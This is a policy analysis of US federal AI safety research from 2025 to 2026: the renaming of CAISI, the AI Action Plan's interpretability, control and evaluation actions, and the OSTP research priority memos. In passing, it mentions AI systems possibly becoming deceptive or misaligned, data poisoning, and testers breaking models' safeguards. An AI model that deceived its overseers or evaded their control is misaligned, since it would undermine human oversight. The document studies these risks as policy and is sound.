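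Some subjects that NIST had played down in 2025 later returned in a different setting. One group, called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), will work with IARPA on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. A method for catching a model's false statements could also help the public, but the group has not been asked to study how false statements spread through society. Another group will develop tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts for ARIA, the NIST programme that tests AI in its social setting. NIST is therefore continuing research on societal effects, though this is not among the tasks that Lutnick gave CAISI.

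### The unfinished rewriting of the Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It groups their work under four functions. "Govern" covers an organisation's general policies and responsibilities, while "map", "measure" and "manage" cover finding, assessing and dealing with the risks of a particular system. The framework also lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system, including safety, security, privacy protection, outputs that people can explain, and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias.

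The White House's July 2025 Action Plan called for revising NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) to eliminate references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. NIST acknowledges the instruction on the framework's web page, below a notice that a revised version is in progress. In August 2026 the notice was still there, and NIST still posted the 2023 text, which calls for AI that is "equitable and accountable", treats sustainability as a core concept and describes the framework as "rights-preserving".

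NIST had therefore accepted the instruction but not yet carried it out. How much the framework changes will depend on how its editors interpret the request. They could delete a few passing references and leave the seven characteristics of a trustworthy system alone, since the White House did not ask them to remove fairness or bias by name. Or they could decide that fairness falls under diversity, equity and inclusion, and remove it from those characteristics. Removing it would matter for research, because NIST's scientists develop measurements for the qualities that the framework asks organisations to manage.

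The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires NIST to produce the AI Risk Management Framework, so the administration can rewrite the framework but cannot remove the requirement to have one. No law requires CAISI to exist, although members of Congress have introduced a bill to establish it in law.

### Same mission or new priorities

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI policy, welcomed the June announcement as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". His reasons, quoted by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, were that CAISI would still evaluate models, look for security flaws and examine the risks of both American and foreign systems. Carson took this as a sign that the administration saw innovation and security as compatible, and urged lawmakers to give CAISI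 enough resources and authority.

Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard Kennedy School, saw the name change as reflecting a deeper shift in national priorities, from public accountability and reducing long-term risks to "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

Later events support Carson's view of the testing. In 2026 CAISI's staff asked for comments on draft practices for evaluating "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using AI, and published practices for responding to incidents during the training and testing of models. Both subjects would have suited AISI. An administration that cared about speed above all would have had little reason to keep funding this work, so Carvao's wording is too strong. The contrast between safety and innovation is also less sharp than the names suggest, since NIST promised to "facilitate safe and responsible AI innovation" when it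 announced AISI's strategic vision in 2024.

Carvao is still right that more than the name changed. Carson's description is accurate about the testing but doesn't mention the consortium's new instructions, the missing research goal or the campaign against foreign regulation. Carson also had a practical reason to stress continuity, because an institute with support from both parties is easier to defend in Congress. The most defensible view is that CAISI inherited AISI's methods and its work on weapons and cyberattacks, but the administration narrowed the range of harms it was to study and gave it a role in economic competition.

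### Directors who did not stay

AISI began with settled leadership. In February 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo introduced Kelly as director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell. By June 2025, much of NIST was under temporary management. *NIST Announcements* (2025), acting NIST director Craig Burkhardt's slides for the agency's advisory committee, lists seven leadership changes, six of which were acting appointments.

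CAISI had two directors in 2026, and neither lasted long. Collin Burns took the post in April and left in less than a week. Officials pushed Burns out over past work at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute, according to Washington Post sources cited in the Ukrainian news report *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026). If those sources are right, the episode shows a recruitment problem for CAISI, because few people know how to test the most advanced models and many of them learned at the companies that build them.

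Chris Fall replaced Burns the same month. Fall had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science during Trump's first term and later worked at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government. He resigned in July after three months, and 24matins noted in *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s’en va* (2026) that nobody had given a reason. A Commerce Department official later said the appointment had been interim from the outset (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). Arvind Raman, by then the director of NIST, became acting head of CAISI while he looked for a permanent one.

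Meanwhile, the White House was taking a larger role in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. He invited them around April, when Burns left and Fall arrived. By October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

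These accounts rest on unnamed officials, but they are consistent with the centre's uncertain standing. The White House had left CAISI off its list of agencies taking part in Gold Eagle, a programme it launched in July to coordinate work on software vulnerabilities. But the centre did have a role in the administration's arrangements for testing advanced models before release. A move to the White House could give its findings more influence over decisions about those models. It would also put the testers closer to political officials and farther from NIST's scientists, who have a reputation for staying out of politics.

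### The second change of name

Trump signed an executive order on 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, that directed federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field, but in the order it covers everything that federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, including ordinary software that makes predictions or recommendations (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Trump also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

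Within two weeks, CAISI adopted the new vocabulary in its own name, becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), although its earlier publications still carry the name CAISI. Unlike the first renaming, this one brought no new research agenda. The six tasks on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page are the same as those of June 2025, except that "SI" replaces "AI" and "NIST staff" replaces two references to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

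The order applies to websites, reports, letters and other documents that are not laws, and agencies have followed it unevenly. NIST retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* on 30 September but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework" there. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence" for science, but six of the 12 projects on one of its lists had "AI" in their titles. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would keep the older term except for models at or near superintelligence in the usual sense. Anyone looking for AI safety research in federal records from late 2026 onwards will need to search for both terms.

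## The research recommendations of the 2025 AI Action Plan

On 23 July 2025, seven weeks after Lutnick renamed CAISI, the White House published the Action Plan, which gave CAISI more work. Its recommendations fall under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. OSTP director Michael Kratsios signed the introduction with two of the President's advisers, David Sacks (AI and cryptocurrency) and Marco Rubio (national security). Most of the recommendations concern matters other than safety research, such as data centres, electricity, exports and job training. Twelve recommendations, in three short sections, contain most of the plan's agenda for AI safety research. None of the twelve specifies an amount of funding, and only one has a timetable.

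Much of the work fell to CAISI, a small part of the Commerce Department. CAISI counted seventeen tasks assigned to it in the plan, from research on AI security to the analysis of global competition. According to NIST (2026), more than 25 recommendations name NIST.

### Interpretability, control and robustness

The 2025 AI Action Plan states that engineers understand in general terms how a large language model works but "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output". This makes it hard to predict what a model will do next, and so hard to use it in defence, national security or other work where lives are at stake. According to the plan, fundamental breakthroughs on these problems would let the United States make fuller use of AI in national security.

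In this argument, unpredictability is mainly an obstacle to using AI. People concerned about very capable systems also worry that an unpredictable system may do serious harm once it is in use. Both concerns justify much of the same research, since a method for explaining a model's decisions would help a military commander as well as a researcher looking for hidden aims. But a defence agency will want to start with the systems it plans to use, while someone worried about losing control of AI would start with the most capable models, whoever owns them.

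The White House recommended three actions. The most precise was a technology development programme on all three research subjects, led by DARPA in collaboration with CAISI and NSF.

The 2025 AI Action Plan recommends that the next National AI R&D Strategic Plan, written by the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), prioritise fundamental advances in interpretability, control and robustness. The preceding section of the Action Plan recommends that the same document prioritise research into new ways of making AI more capable. The Action Plan does not rank the two priorities, so officials could follow both recommendations while giving most of the money to capabilities research.

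The third action was a hackathon that the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF and academic partners were to coordinate. They would invite talented people from American universities to test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security vulnerabilities". "Use control" probably means the ability to restrict who can use a system and for what, but the White House did not define it. It also did not say whose systems the participants would test or whether the results would be public.

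The White House returned to robustness in the infrastructure pillar, where it called for AI in safety-critical work to detect changes in its own performance and warn of attacks such as data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from). It also asked the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to publish an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies, in consultation with the Defense Department and CAISI.

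### Evaluations and national security tests

The other nine actions are about testing AI systems and finding people who can do it.

| Section of the plan | Action | Responsible bodies | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Guidelines and resources to help agencies run their own evaluations | NIST, including CAISI | None |
| Evaluations | Science of measuring and evaluating models | NIST, Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies | None |
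| Evaluations | Meetings to share good practice in building evaluations | CAISI | At least twice a year |
| Evaluations | Testbeds for trying out AI in secure, real-world settings | Energy Department and NSF | None |
| Evaluations | Use of the NIST AI Consortium to develop measurement methods | Commerce Department | None |
| National security | Tests of frontier models, the most advanced available | CAISI, with AI developers and expert agencies | None |
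| National security | Assessments of adversaries' AI systems | CAISI, with national security agencies | None |
| National security | Recruitment of leading AI researchers | Federal agencies, including NIST, CAISI, and the Energy and Defense Departments | None |
| National security | Building and updating national security evaluations | CAISI, national security agencies and research institutions | None |

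The White House thought that rigorous evaluations could help define and measure reliability in regulated industries, and suggested that regulators explore using them over time when applying existing law. For example, a medical device regulator might ask how often a diagnostic model missed a tumour in a standard test. The suggestion is surprising because other parts of the plan aim to remove regulation. It also makes the measurement research more important, since a poorly designed test could keep a good product off the market or let a bad one through.

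The case for national security testing depends on the American lead in AI. As long as American models are the most capable, testing them for dangerous capabilities also helps predict what foreign adversaries will soon have.

The White House added radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and explosives to the subjects Lutnick had given CAISI in June. Like Lutnick, it left out Biden's request for tests of whether a model could act maliciously on its own. CAISI could still run such tests, because the plan's introduction calls for monitoring "emerging and unforeseen risks".

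### How analysts received the plan

Groups that favour AI safeguards largely welcomed these sections. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) described a call for "major investment" in interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan. It thought many of the provisions were part of an emerging bipartisan consensus. It objected to other parts of the plan, such as withholding federal money from states with "onerous" AI laws, which it feared would deepen partisan divisions.

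ARI had good reason to see a consensus. In December 2024, a House task force led by a Republican and a Democrat had recommended advancing AI evaluations, as the House Science Committee noted. The committee had also approved a bill that year to authorize a centre similar to CAISI. ARI's phrase "major investment" was more optimistic, since the White House had written less than a page on the subject and set aside no money for it.

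The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) called the research agenda ambitious and recognised proposals like its own in it. FAS had also argued that the government should favour interpretable AI when it buys systems, especially for high-stakes uses, but the White House did not adopt that idea in the plan. The plan's recommendation on buying language models is about ideological bias, so it gives suppliers no reason to make their models easier to explain. A purchasing rule like the one FAS wanted could have encouraged companies to pay for some of the research themselves.

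In the Brookings collection, Raj Korpan saw the plan much less favourably, as a turn away from safe and accountable AI towards rapid deployment by private companies. His description fits the plan as a whole better than it fits these twelve recommendations.

Analysts at CSET revisited the plan after four months in comments published by CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO, 2025). Owen Daniels inferred the administration's immediate priorities from three executive orders on data centres, bias in AI and technology exports, which were issued at about the same time as the plan. Jessica Ji warned that CAISI already had a long list of priorities and might struggle to carry out everything the White House had assigned to it. The later turnover of CAISI's directors made her concern more serious.

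People more interested in faster innovation tended to focus on other parts of the plan. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) praised the White House for considering the whole AI economy, from energy to applications, and called the plan "a full-stack industrial and diplomatic strategy". It also noted that Kratsios, in his January 2026 testimony to Congress, summarized the plan as three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, securing energy dominance and exporting American technology. These did not include research on how models work, even though his office had led the drafting of the plan.

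### The one-year audit

The Wilson Center, a research organisation in Washington, audited the plan's recommendations as they stood on 27 August 2026. It counted 103, while NIST had described them as "over 90". Counting them is difficult partly because the plan repeats some of them. For example, the recommendation to build and update national security evaluations appears under national security and again, word for word, under biosecurity.

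| Status on 27 August 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Completed a public administrative output | 7 | 7% |
| Partly implemented | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

The Wilson Center looked for public evidence of what agencies had done about each recommendation. It mostly found guidance, calls for proposals, task forces and programme announcements, and much less evidence that agencies had spent money, trained workers or finished building anything. "Completed" therefore means that an agency has produced the document or set up the programme that the White House wanted, not that the policy has worked.

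Agencies may have ignored the 33 recommendations in the last group, or they may have acted on some of them in secret. Secrecy could plausibly explain the lack of public evidence for some national security work, but not for an event meant to attract university researchers. Agencies have done at least as much as the public evidence shows, and possibly considerably more.

The Wilson Center also noticed that agencies had done best on recommendations they could satisfy by issuing a document, and worse on those that required appropriations, construction or sustained coordination with one another. The twelve research actions mostly follow this pattern.

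### What became of the research actions

DARPA, NSF and CAISI launched AI Forge, a university research programme, in response to the first recommendation. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), published eleven months after the plan, lists the programme's 15 challenges. NSF said that a forum of universities, companies and agencies would launch in summer 2026 to fund and manage the projects. In late August, the forum's website, hosted by GovSignals, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges or active projects.

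The National Plan remains unfinished, so the recommendation about its priorities has had no effect through that route.

None of the five federal bodies appears to have held the hackathon or announced a date for it. In March 2026, NIST gave its advisory committee a presentation that matched its own work to the plan's recommendations, but it left out the hackathon. The only hackathons in the presentation are for NIST employees learning to use AI. The White House had not named a leader, so each agency could wait for another to start.

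CAISI has brought in some academic help through agreements with Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Illinois and others, for purposes such as access to private benchmarks. These agreements may produce more careful work than a hackathon would, but they do not replace an open call, in which a student with an unusual idea could find a weakness that the established testers had missed.

Progress on evaluations is easier to find, although some of it fits the recommendations loosely. NIST cited two drafts as progress on the guidelines that would help agencies run their own evaluations. The first describes practices for automated tests and is written for evaluators in general. The second outlines cybersecurity controls for AI, which could help an agency protect a system, but it is not a guide to evaluating one.

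The mismatch is clearer for the twice-yearly meetings, where CAISI was supposed to bring federal agencies and researchers together to share what they had learned about building evaluations. NIST instead listed public webinars from its Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from CAISI. The March webinar, on international AI standards, drew more than 1,700 registrations. The April webinar, on building measurement into systems of AI agents, was closer to the subject. A webinar can reach far more people than a workshop, but it gives testers less chance to compare methods or discuss failures they would rather not publicise. CAISI did hold a workshop on classifying agents' tool use, which was closer to what the White House described.

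Measurement research continued across NIST. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), the agency introduced its AI Technology Evaluation platform in July 2026 and will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. NSF has funded testbeds in areas including agriculture, transport and disaster response. The consortium's new remit and call for members in May 2026 met the last of the evaluation recommendations, at least formally.

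National security testing is the best established of these activities. The Wilson Center cited CAISI's reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and its preliminary assessment with UK AISI of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities. The Center took these reports as proof that CAISI had a working evaluation programme, but could not find out how other agencies used the results, for example in deciding which systems to buy.

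All three of those models are Chinese. CAISI's agreements with American developers waive the usual terms of service so that its staff can try to break the models' safeguards. In return, CAISI shares its results in confidence. Developers might refuse to cooperate without that promise, but as a result the public learns more from CAISI about the weaknesses of Chinese models than about those of American ones. In August 2026, the White House added to the secrecy by finalising a voluntary framework for testing frontier models without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

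### Goals without a budget

Critics can fairly object that the White House named research goals without funding them. It could not appropriate money, but it could have stated how much it intended to request or told agencies how much of their existing budgets to use. It did neither for any of the twelve actions.

The objection is weaker as an explanation of what happened next, because agencies could find large amounts of money for a recommendation when they wanted to. The White House also attached no sum to its recommendation for automated laboratories, which scientists can operate remotely with the help of AI. NSF soon offered up to $100 million for a network of them, according to the House Science Committee, and funding for the network has since grown to $400 million, including $380 million from NSF. NSF and the chip company NVIDIA together committed another $152 million to open AI models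 for science, which were also a theme of the plan.

AI Forge looks small next to these programmes. DARPA described projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, each lasting up to a year. Neither DARPA nor NSF gave a total budget when announcing the programme. Forty projects at $3 million each would cost $120 million, less than a third of the sum for the automated laboratories. The comparison is imperfect because laboratories need expensive equipment, and AI Forge is also meant to give universities access to companies' models and computing power. Even so, funding for using AI in science came sooner, and in larger known amounts, than funding for understanding and controlling AI.

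A shortage of money also cannot fully explain which recommendations were acted on. A hackathon would cost little by federal standards, yet it has not happened, while the more expensive DARPA programme has at least begun. The most obvious difference is that only the DARPA programme had a leader. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with what the Wilson Center found about recommendations that depend on several agencies working together.

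CAISI had a leading role in many of the recommendations, but it had to draw on the same staff for each new task. The White House recommended recruiting leading AI researchers but offered no money for salaries, although the agencies would be bidding against AI companies for them. By December 2025 CAISI was inviting outsiders to help as employees, guest researchers or non-profit partners.

That month Senator Margaret Wood Hassan introduced a bill with the kind of detail missing from the White House's hackathon proposal. According to Congress.wiki's *Reliable Artificial Intelligence Research Act of 2025* (2025), the Department of Homeland Security alone would run prize contests on interpretability and robustness. The contests would start within 270 days of the bill becoming law, and the department would report to Congress on the results and the remaining gaps. The bill would authorize $10 million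 through FY2030.

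## The National Plan and the yearly priorities memos

The Action Plan called for a new edition of the National Plan, the general multi-year strategy for AI research across all federal agencies. A priorities memo guides a single year's budget proposals. OSTP uses both to steer federal AI research, so they are good places to see how it ranks safety against other subjects.

### One safety strategy in three editions

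The Obama administration published the first National Plan in 2016, with seven strategies. The fourth, to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, called for research on explaining AI decisions, verifying that a system does what its designers intended, and defending systems against attack. It also called for ways to keep future systems aligned with their designers' goals if they become able to rewrite their own software.

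The safety and security strategy stayed in the plan through two changes of party in the White House. The first Trump administration kept it in the 2019 update, which added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with the private sector. The Biden administration kept it in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), whose only new strategy, the ninth, was on international collaboration. Officials had reviewed the 2019 strategies and found them broadly valid, according to *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025) from NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research.

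The Biden administration changed the argument for the strategies. The summary that NITRD published with the plan said that to seize the opportunities of AI, "the nation must first work to manage its risks". It also justified federal research on economic grounds, as a way to solve problems that other sectors would not address on their own. In 2025, the second Trump administration kept the economic justification but dropped the idea that managing risks comes first.

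### The April 2025 request for comments

On 29 April 2025, NITRD's coordinating office asked the public, on OSTP's behalf, how to rewrite the previous administration's plan so that the United States could become the "unrivaled world leader" in AI. The new plan would cover the next three to five years. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025) set a one-month deadline for replies and a preferred length of two pages.

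In the notice, officials suggested twelve areas that the government might prioritize, including new algorithms and hardware, AI for scientific discovery, national security, robots and AI agents, and education for workers. The words "safety" and "interpretability" do not appear in the notice. The closest entries are "research into AI standards, security and reliability" and work on systems capable of "reasoning, adaptability, and robustness in dynamic environments". The second treats robustness mainly as the ability to cope when conditions change. Officials added that many other areas could also be relevant.

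The notice put more weight on the general principle that the government should pay particular attention to research that serves the national interest but that industry is unlikely to do because it doesn't promise a quick commercial return. Officials gave national security, resilient infrastructure and scientific discovery as examples.

They did not apply the test to safety research, where it gives mixed results. A company has good reason to pay for work that makes its own model more reliable, because it can then sell more of it. It has less reason to pay for a public test that exposes the weaknesses of every company's models, including its own, or to publish a method that competitors can copy. The test therefore favours federal spending on shared evaluation methods and basic science over spending to improve particular products.

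NITRD later posted 333 responses. OSTP also planned to consider the comments it had already received on the Action Plan, of which NITRD had posted 10,068.

### Conflicting advice

Three of the responses came from think tanks that wanted different things from the new plan. In *Securing America’s AI Future* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which specialises in defence and foreign policy, applied the government's own test. It estimated that American firms had invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times as much as Chinese firms, but thought commercial incentives would still leave some research underfunded. It wanted agencies to fund ambitious projects on robustness, reliability and interpretability. Its main reason was that agencies take a risk when they use a system in operations without being able to tell how it reaches its answers, and many will avoid using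 such a system at all.

CNAS also argued that the government was well placed to develop evaluations for highly capable systems. A federal body is neutral between companies, can continue the work for years, and has access to classified information, all to a greater degree than a company testing its own model.

CNAS also argued for research that assumes AI will keep improving quickly. It acknowledged that this might not happen, but said such research would be most valuable in the futures where AI changes the most. This is a sound reason to fund some work on problems that do not yet exist. It does not establish how much work to fund, since an agency could use the same reasoning to justify research on any number of unlikely futures.

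The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) was more direct about loss of control. In IAPS's *Response to OSTP RFI*, it warned that AI systems might become "deceptive or even misaligned" as they grew more autonomous. It recommended four research goals:

- stronger security, reliability and capability assessments for models
- secure supply chains and infrastructure
- methods for monitoring what adversaries' AI can do
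- evaluating and securing systems made up of several AI agents

IAPS had also surveyed experts on 105 areas of AI reliability and security research to find the most promising. It is hard to choose among topics under a heading as broad as "safety and security", and OSTP could have used a survey like that to do so.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which favours rapid adoption of new technology, thought the 2023 plan was already too concerned with harm. ITIF's *Comments to OSTP and NITRD* accepted the plan's range of topics but objected to its assumption that benefits would follow once the risks were under control. ITIF argued that making AI safer does not guarantee that people will find it useful or adopt it. It asked OSTP to revisit all nine strategies with "unlocking AI" as the guiding goal.

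ITIF was right that the plan's summary puts managing risks first. But ITIF's own proposals were closer to safety research than its criticism suggests. One example was the Veterans Health Administration, which was piloting an AI tool that gives diabetic patients health information. The agency might decide that reliability matters most and then find many possible techniques for improving it, such as better document retrieval, filters for false statements, and warnings when the model's confidence is low. ITIF noted that little research shows which of these techniques matter most in practice, and it wanted the new plan to fill that gap by linking design choices to measured results. It also asked for research on removing false statements from AI-generated training data, because a model trained on them could compound the errors.

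CNAS and IAPS could have supported all of that. The three organisations disagreed over research with no current users. If the purpose of federal research is adoption, research on a health agency's chatbot should come before research on deceptive models that nobody has built yet. But if the purpose includes preparing for much more capable systems, postponing the research on deceptive models could leave too little time to develop the methods.

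### The plan that has not appeared

OSTP does not appear to have published the new National Plan by the end of August 2026. The FY2028 priorities memo, published in July 2026, draws its recommendations from *Science: A New Golden Age* and does not mention a National Plan. The Wilson Center's end-of-August list of the administration's major documents related to the Action Plan includes *Science: A New Golden Age* but no new edition of the National Plan. Neither omission is conclusive alone.

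Stan (2026), in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*, referred that month to "the AI plan OSTP still owes". This almost certainly meant an AI plan called for by the national security science strategy, which the White House had just released and which was the subject of the article, rather than the National Plan. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the strategy gives OSTP and the National Security Council the job of coordinating more detailed plans for individual technologies. Those plans are supposed to explain how the United States will compete in each field and to "account for competitor moves and countermoves".

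OSTP therefore had two AI plans to deliver. The National Plan would cover both civilian and military research, and universities would be among its main readers. The other plan would treat AI as a matter of national security and rivalry with other countries. The National Plan was to be the "2025" plan, and the White House set no deadline for the other.

Because of the delay, the 2023 edition is still the most recent National Plan. Its safety strategy is intact, but the administration has announced that it wants to replace the plan. An agency official could cite the 2023 edition in a budget proposal, though probably to little effect. In practice, the yearly memos have become more important.

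### Safety subjects in the FY2027 memo

In September 2025, Vought and Kratsios sent agencies a memo of research priorities headed by AI and quantum computing, according to Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025). The first of the memo's five broad priorities is leadership in critical and emerging technologies, and AI is listed first under it.

The White House named four areas of basic AI research. The first two, new architectures and techniques that perform well or need less data, would make AI more capable. The other two were effectively safety research, though not labeled as such: "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", and robustness against attackers, together with resilience and security.

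The memo does not define controllability or steerability, and the two terms overlap. Researchers usually call a model steerable if people can adjust how it behaves, for example by making it more cautious with medical questions. Controllability tends to be broader and includes whether people can stop or correct a system. Either would fit the Action Plan's meaning of control.

The White House listed evaluation lower down, as an "additional" priority. It asked for better ways to measure AI systems and gave reliability, accuracy and robustness as examples. It did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities, which CAISI was already running. Elsewhere in the memo, it asked for trustworthy autonomous systems in space and missile defence.

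The same memo said that "woke ideology" had weighed down earlier federal research. Six months before, NIST had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its agreement with consortium members. The FY2027 memo shows that the administration did not object to technical safety research as long as it went under other names. Outside advice may also have influenced the memo, since the White House chose much the same subjects as CNAS and, like ITIF, wanted more data for training AI. But the Action Plan had already endorsed both the subjects and the call for more data, so the White House could have taken them from there rather than from the comments.

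### The FY2028 memo and the Genesis Mission

Ten months later, on 21 July 2026, Kratsios and Vought sent agencies a memo with a different structure. It starts with basic research in five groups of disciplines, from physics to biology. It then sets out six national missions, followed by sections on AI as a tool for science, on research facilities and on manufacturing. The second half covers how agencies should fund research, with proposals for longer grants, faster grants and prizes.

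AI is prominent throughout, but nearly always as something for scientists to use. The AI mission is the Genesis Mission, the Department of Energy's programme for AI in science, which Kratsios and Vought told agencies to treat as "a central R&D priority". They wanted four kinds of spending to support AI in science:

- research that uses AI as a new instrument of discovery
- AI models trained for particular scientific fields
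- scientific data prepared for AI
- laboratories and instruments that AI can operate

Interpretability, controllability, steerability, robustness against attackers, and methods for evaluating AI are missing. The nearest thing to a safety requirement is the call for "reliable operation in real-world environments" in the robotics mission.

In the memo, Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to invest in laboratories where AI systems generate hypotheses, run experiments, interpret the results and start again, all in real time. They also wanted AI to control large experiments autonomously. A scientist in charge of such a laboratory would need to know when the system had misread its instruments or was about to do something dangerous with the equipment, but the memo does not request research on that.

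Kratsios and Vought justified the emphasis on science by writing that the Genesis Mission would put AI to work in research instead of "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". That sentence describes only one programme and does not tell other agencies to avoid AI research. But Kratsios and Vought repeated the idea when they asked agencies to use AI for discovery and to favour work that industry is unlikely to do.

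The worry about crowding makes sense for research on larger and more capable language models, where a federal grant would be tiny next to companies' own spending. It is less convincing for safety research. AI companies fund some interpretability work, but total private investment in AI is a poor guide to how much goes to one subfield or how much of the work companies publish. A year earlier, CNAS had instead concluded from the same abundance of private money that the government should fund what companies leave out. OSTP had used the same test in its own request for comments and still suggested research on security and reliability.

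### A demotion or a change of format

The change may have happened because the White House now cares less about safety research, or because the memo's new layout had no place for the subject. The rest of the memo and other documents from the same summer can help show which explanation is right.

Kratsios and Vought were probably not singling out safety for demotion, because they also dropped other AI topics from the previous year. These included new AI architectures and data-efficient techniques, although the administration has never shown any doubts about making AI more capable. The topics they kept, such as scientific data and robotics, fitted the new emphasis on discovery and industry.

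Other favoured subjects also disappeared from the FY2028 memo. The FY2027 memo has a full paragraph on Golden Dome, the President's missile defence project, and another on biosafety and biosecurity, but neither Golden Dome nor biosecurity appears by name in the later memo. Golden Dome was plainly still a priority, because it appeared in the national security science strategy less than a month later. A subject's omission from the FY2028 memo is therefore weak evidence that the White House has lost interest in it.

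But the layout does not fully explain what the memo omits. Its detailed paragraph on mathematics and computer science could easily have included basic research on AI, such as work on interpretability or robustness. The paragraph mentions cryptography, the mathematics of control, the foundations of data science and methods for measuring uncertainty. Kratsios and Vought also listed the technologies that depend on this research, including quantum computing and fusion, but left out AI.

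The best explanation combines the two. The White House stopped treating AI as a main subject of civilian research budgets and started treating it as a tool for other sciences. Safety lost priority as part of that change, and there is no sign that anyone singled it out.

For an agency official proposing interpretability research, the result is much the same as a deliberate demotion. The official now has to argue that the proposal counts as basic computer science, or that industry would not do the work. The official can make either argument because Kratsios and Vought asked agencies to increase the share of basic research and named computer science among the fields to favour. But a colleague proposing an automated chemistry laboratory can cite the Genesis Mission directly, and agencies have to report such proposals in their budget submissions.

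The half of the memo on funding methods could help AI safety research a little. Kratsios and Vought encouraged agencies to make "gap maps", which compare their grants with the unsolved problems in a field to show which important ones they have neglected. An agency that honestly mapped its AI research might well find that safety was one of the gaps. Agencies with at least $3 billion in research funding had 90 days, until 19 October 2026, to submit plans for adopting the new methods. Those plans cover how agencies run their programmes, while the ordinary budget process determines the subjects for FY2028.

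### What stayed on the technology list

The White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), released in August 2026, was the clearest sign that the White House had not given up on these subjects. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires OSTP to produce a science strategy to support each new National Security Strategy. Willrich (2026), in *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy*, noted that no White House document had carried this title since 1995. The strategy calls itself "consistent with" the FY2028 memo, so the White House evidently saw no conflict between the memo and the subjects listed in the strategy's appendix.

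That appendix updates the government's list of critical and emerging technologies, which are or may become important to national security. The White House cut the list from 18 areas to 14. Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR* described this as the first rewrite since February 2024. "AI and autonomy" remains on the list, with twelve subfields, including "interpretability and control" and "adversarial robustness and AI security".

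The earlier *Critical and Emerging Technologies List* also had two safety entries among its ten AI subfields, "AI assurance and assessment techniques" and "technologies for improving AI safety, trust, security, and responsible use". The Biden administration presented that list partly as a guide for work with allies and wanted the technologies to be "aligned with our democratic values", according to OSTP's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Releases Updated Critical and Emerging Technologies List* (2024).

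The table shows whether each document mentions a subject in connection with AI.

| Subject | Technology list, February 2024 | FY2027 memo, September 2025 | FY2028 memo, July 2026 | Technology list, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Yes | No | No | No |
| Assurance | Yes | No | No | No |
| Evaluation or assessment | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Interpretability | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Control | No | Yes | No | Yes |
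| Robustness against attackers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Security of AI systems | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Security is the only one of these subjects on both technology lists. The new entries are more precise in some ways. A researcher would know roughly what belongs under interpretability, whereas "safety, trust, security, and responsible use" could cover almost anything. Dropping assurance and assessment is harder to defend. The new list mentions "assurance" only for the computer supply chain, but a military commander needs evidence that an autonomous system will meet its requirements, and explaining how the system works does not provide all of it.

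The White House cautioned that the listed subfields illustrate each area and are not comprehensive, so assurance research could still qualify. For the same reason, no agency has to fund interpretability. Agencies should have a "dedicated focus" on American leadership in each of the 14 areas, but an agency could meet that expectation for AI with research on drone swarms or autonomous command systems, which are also on the list.

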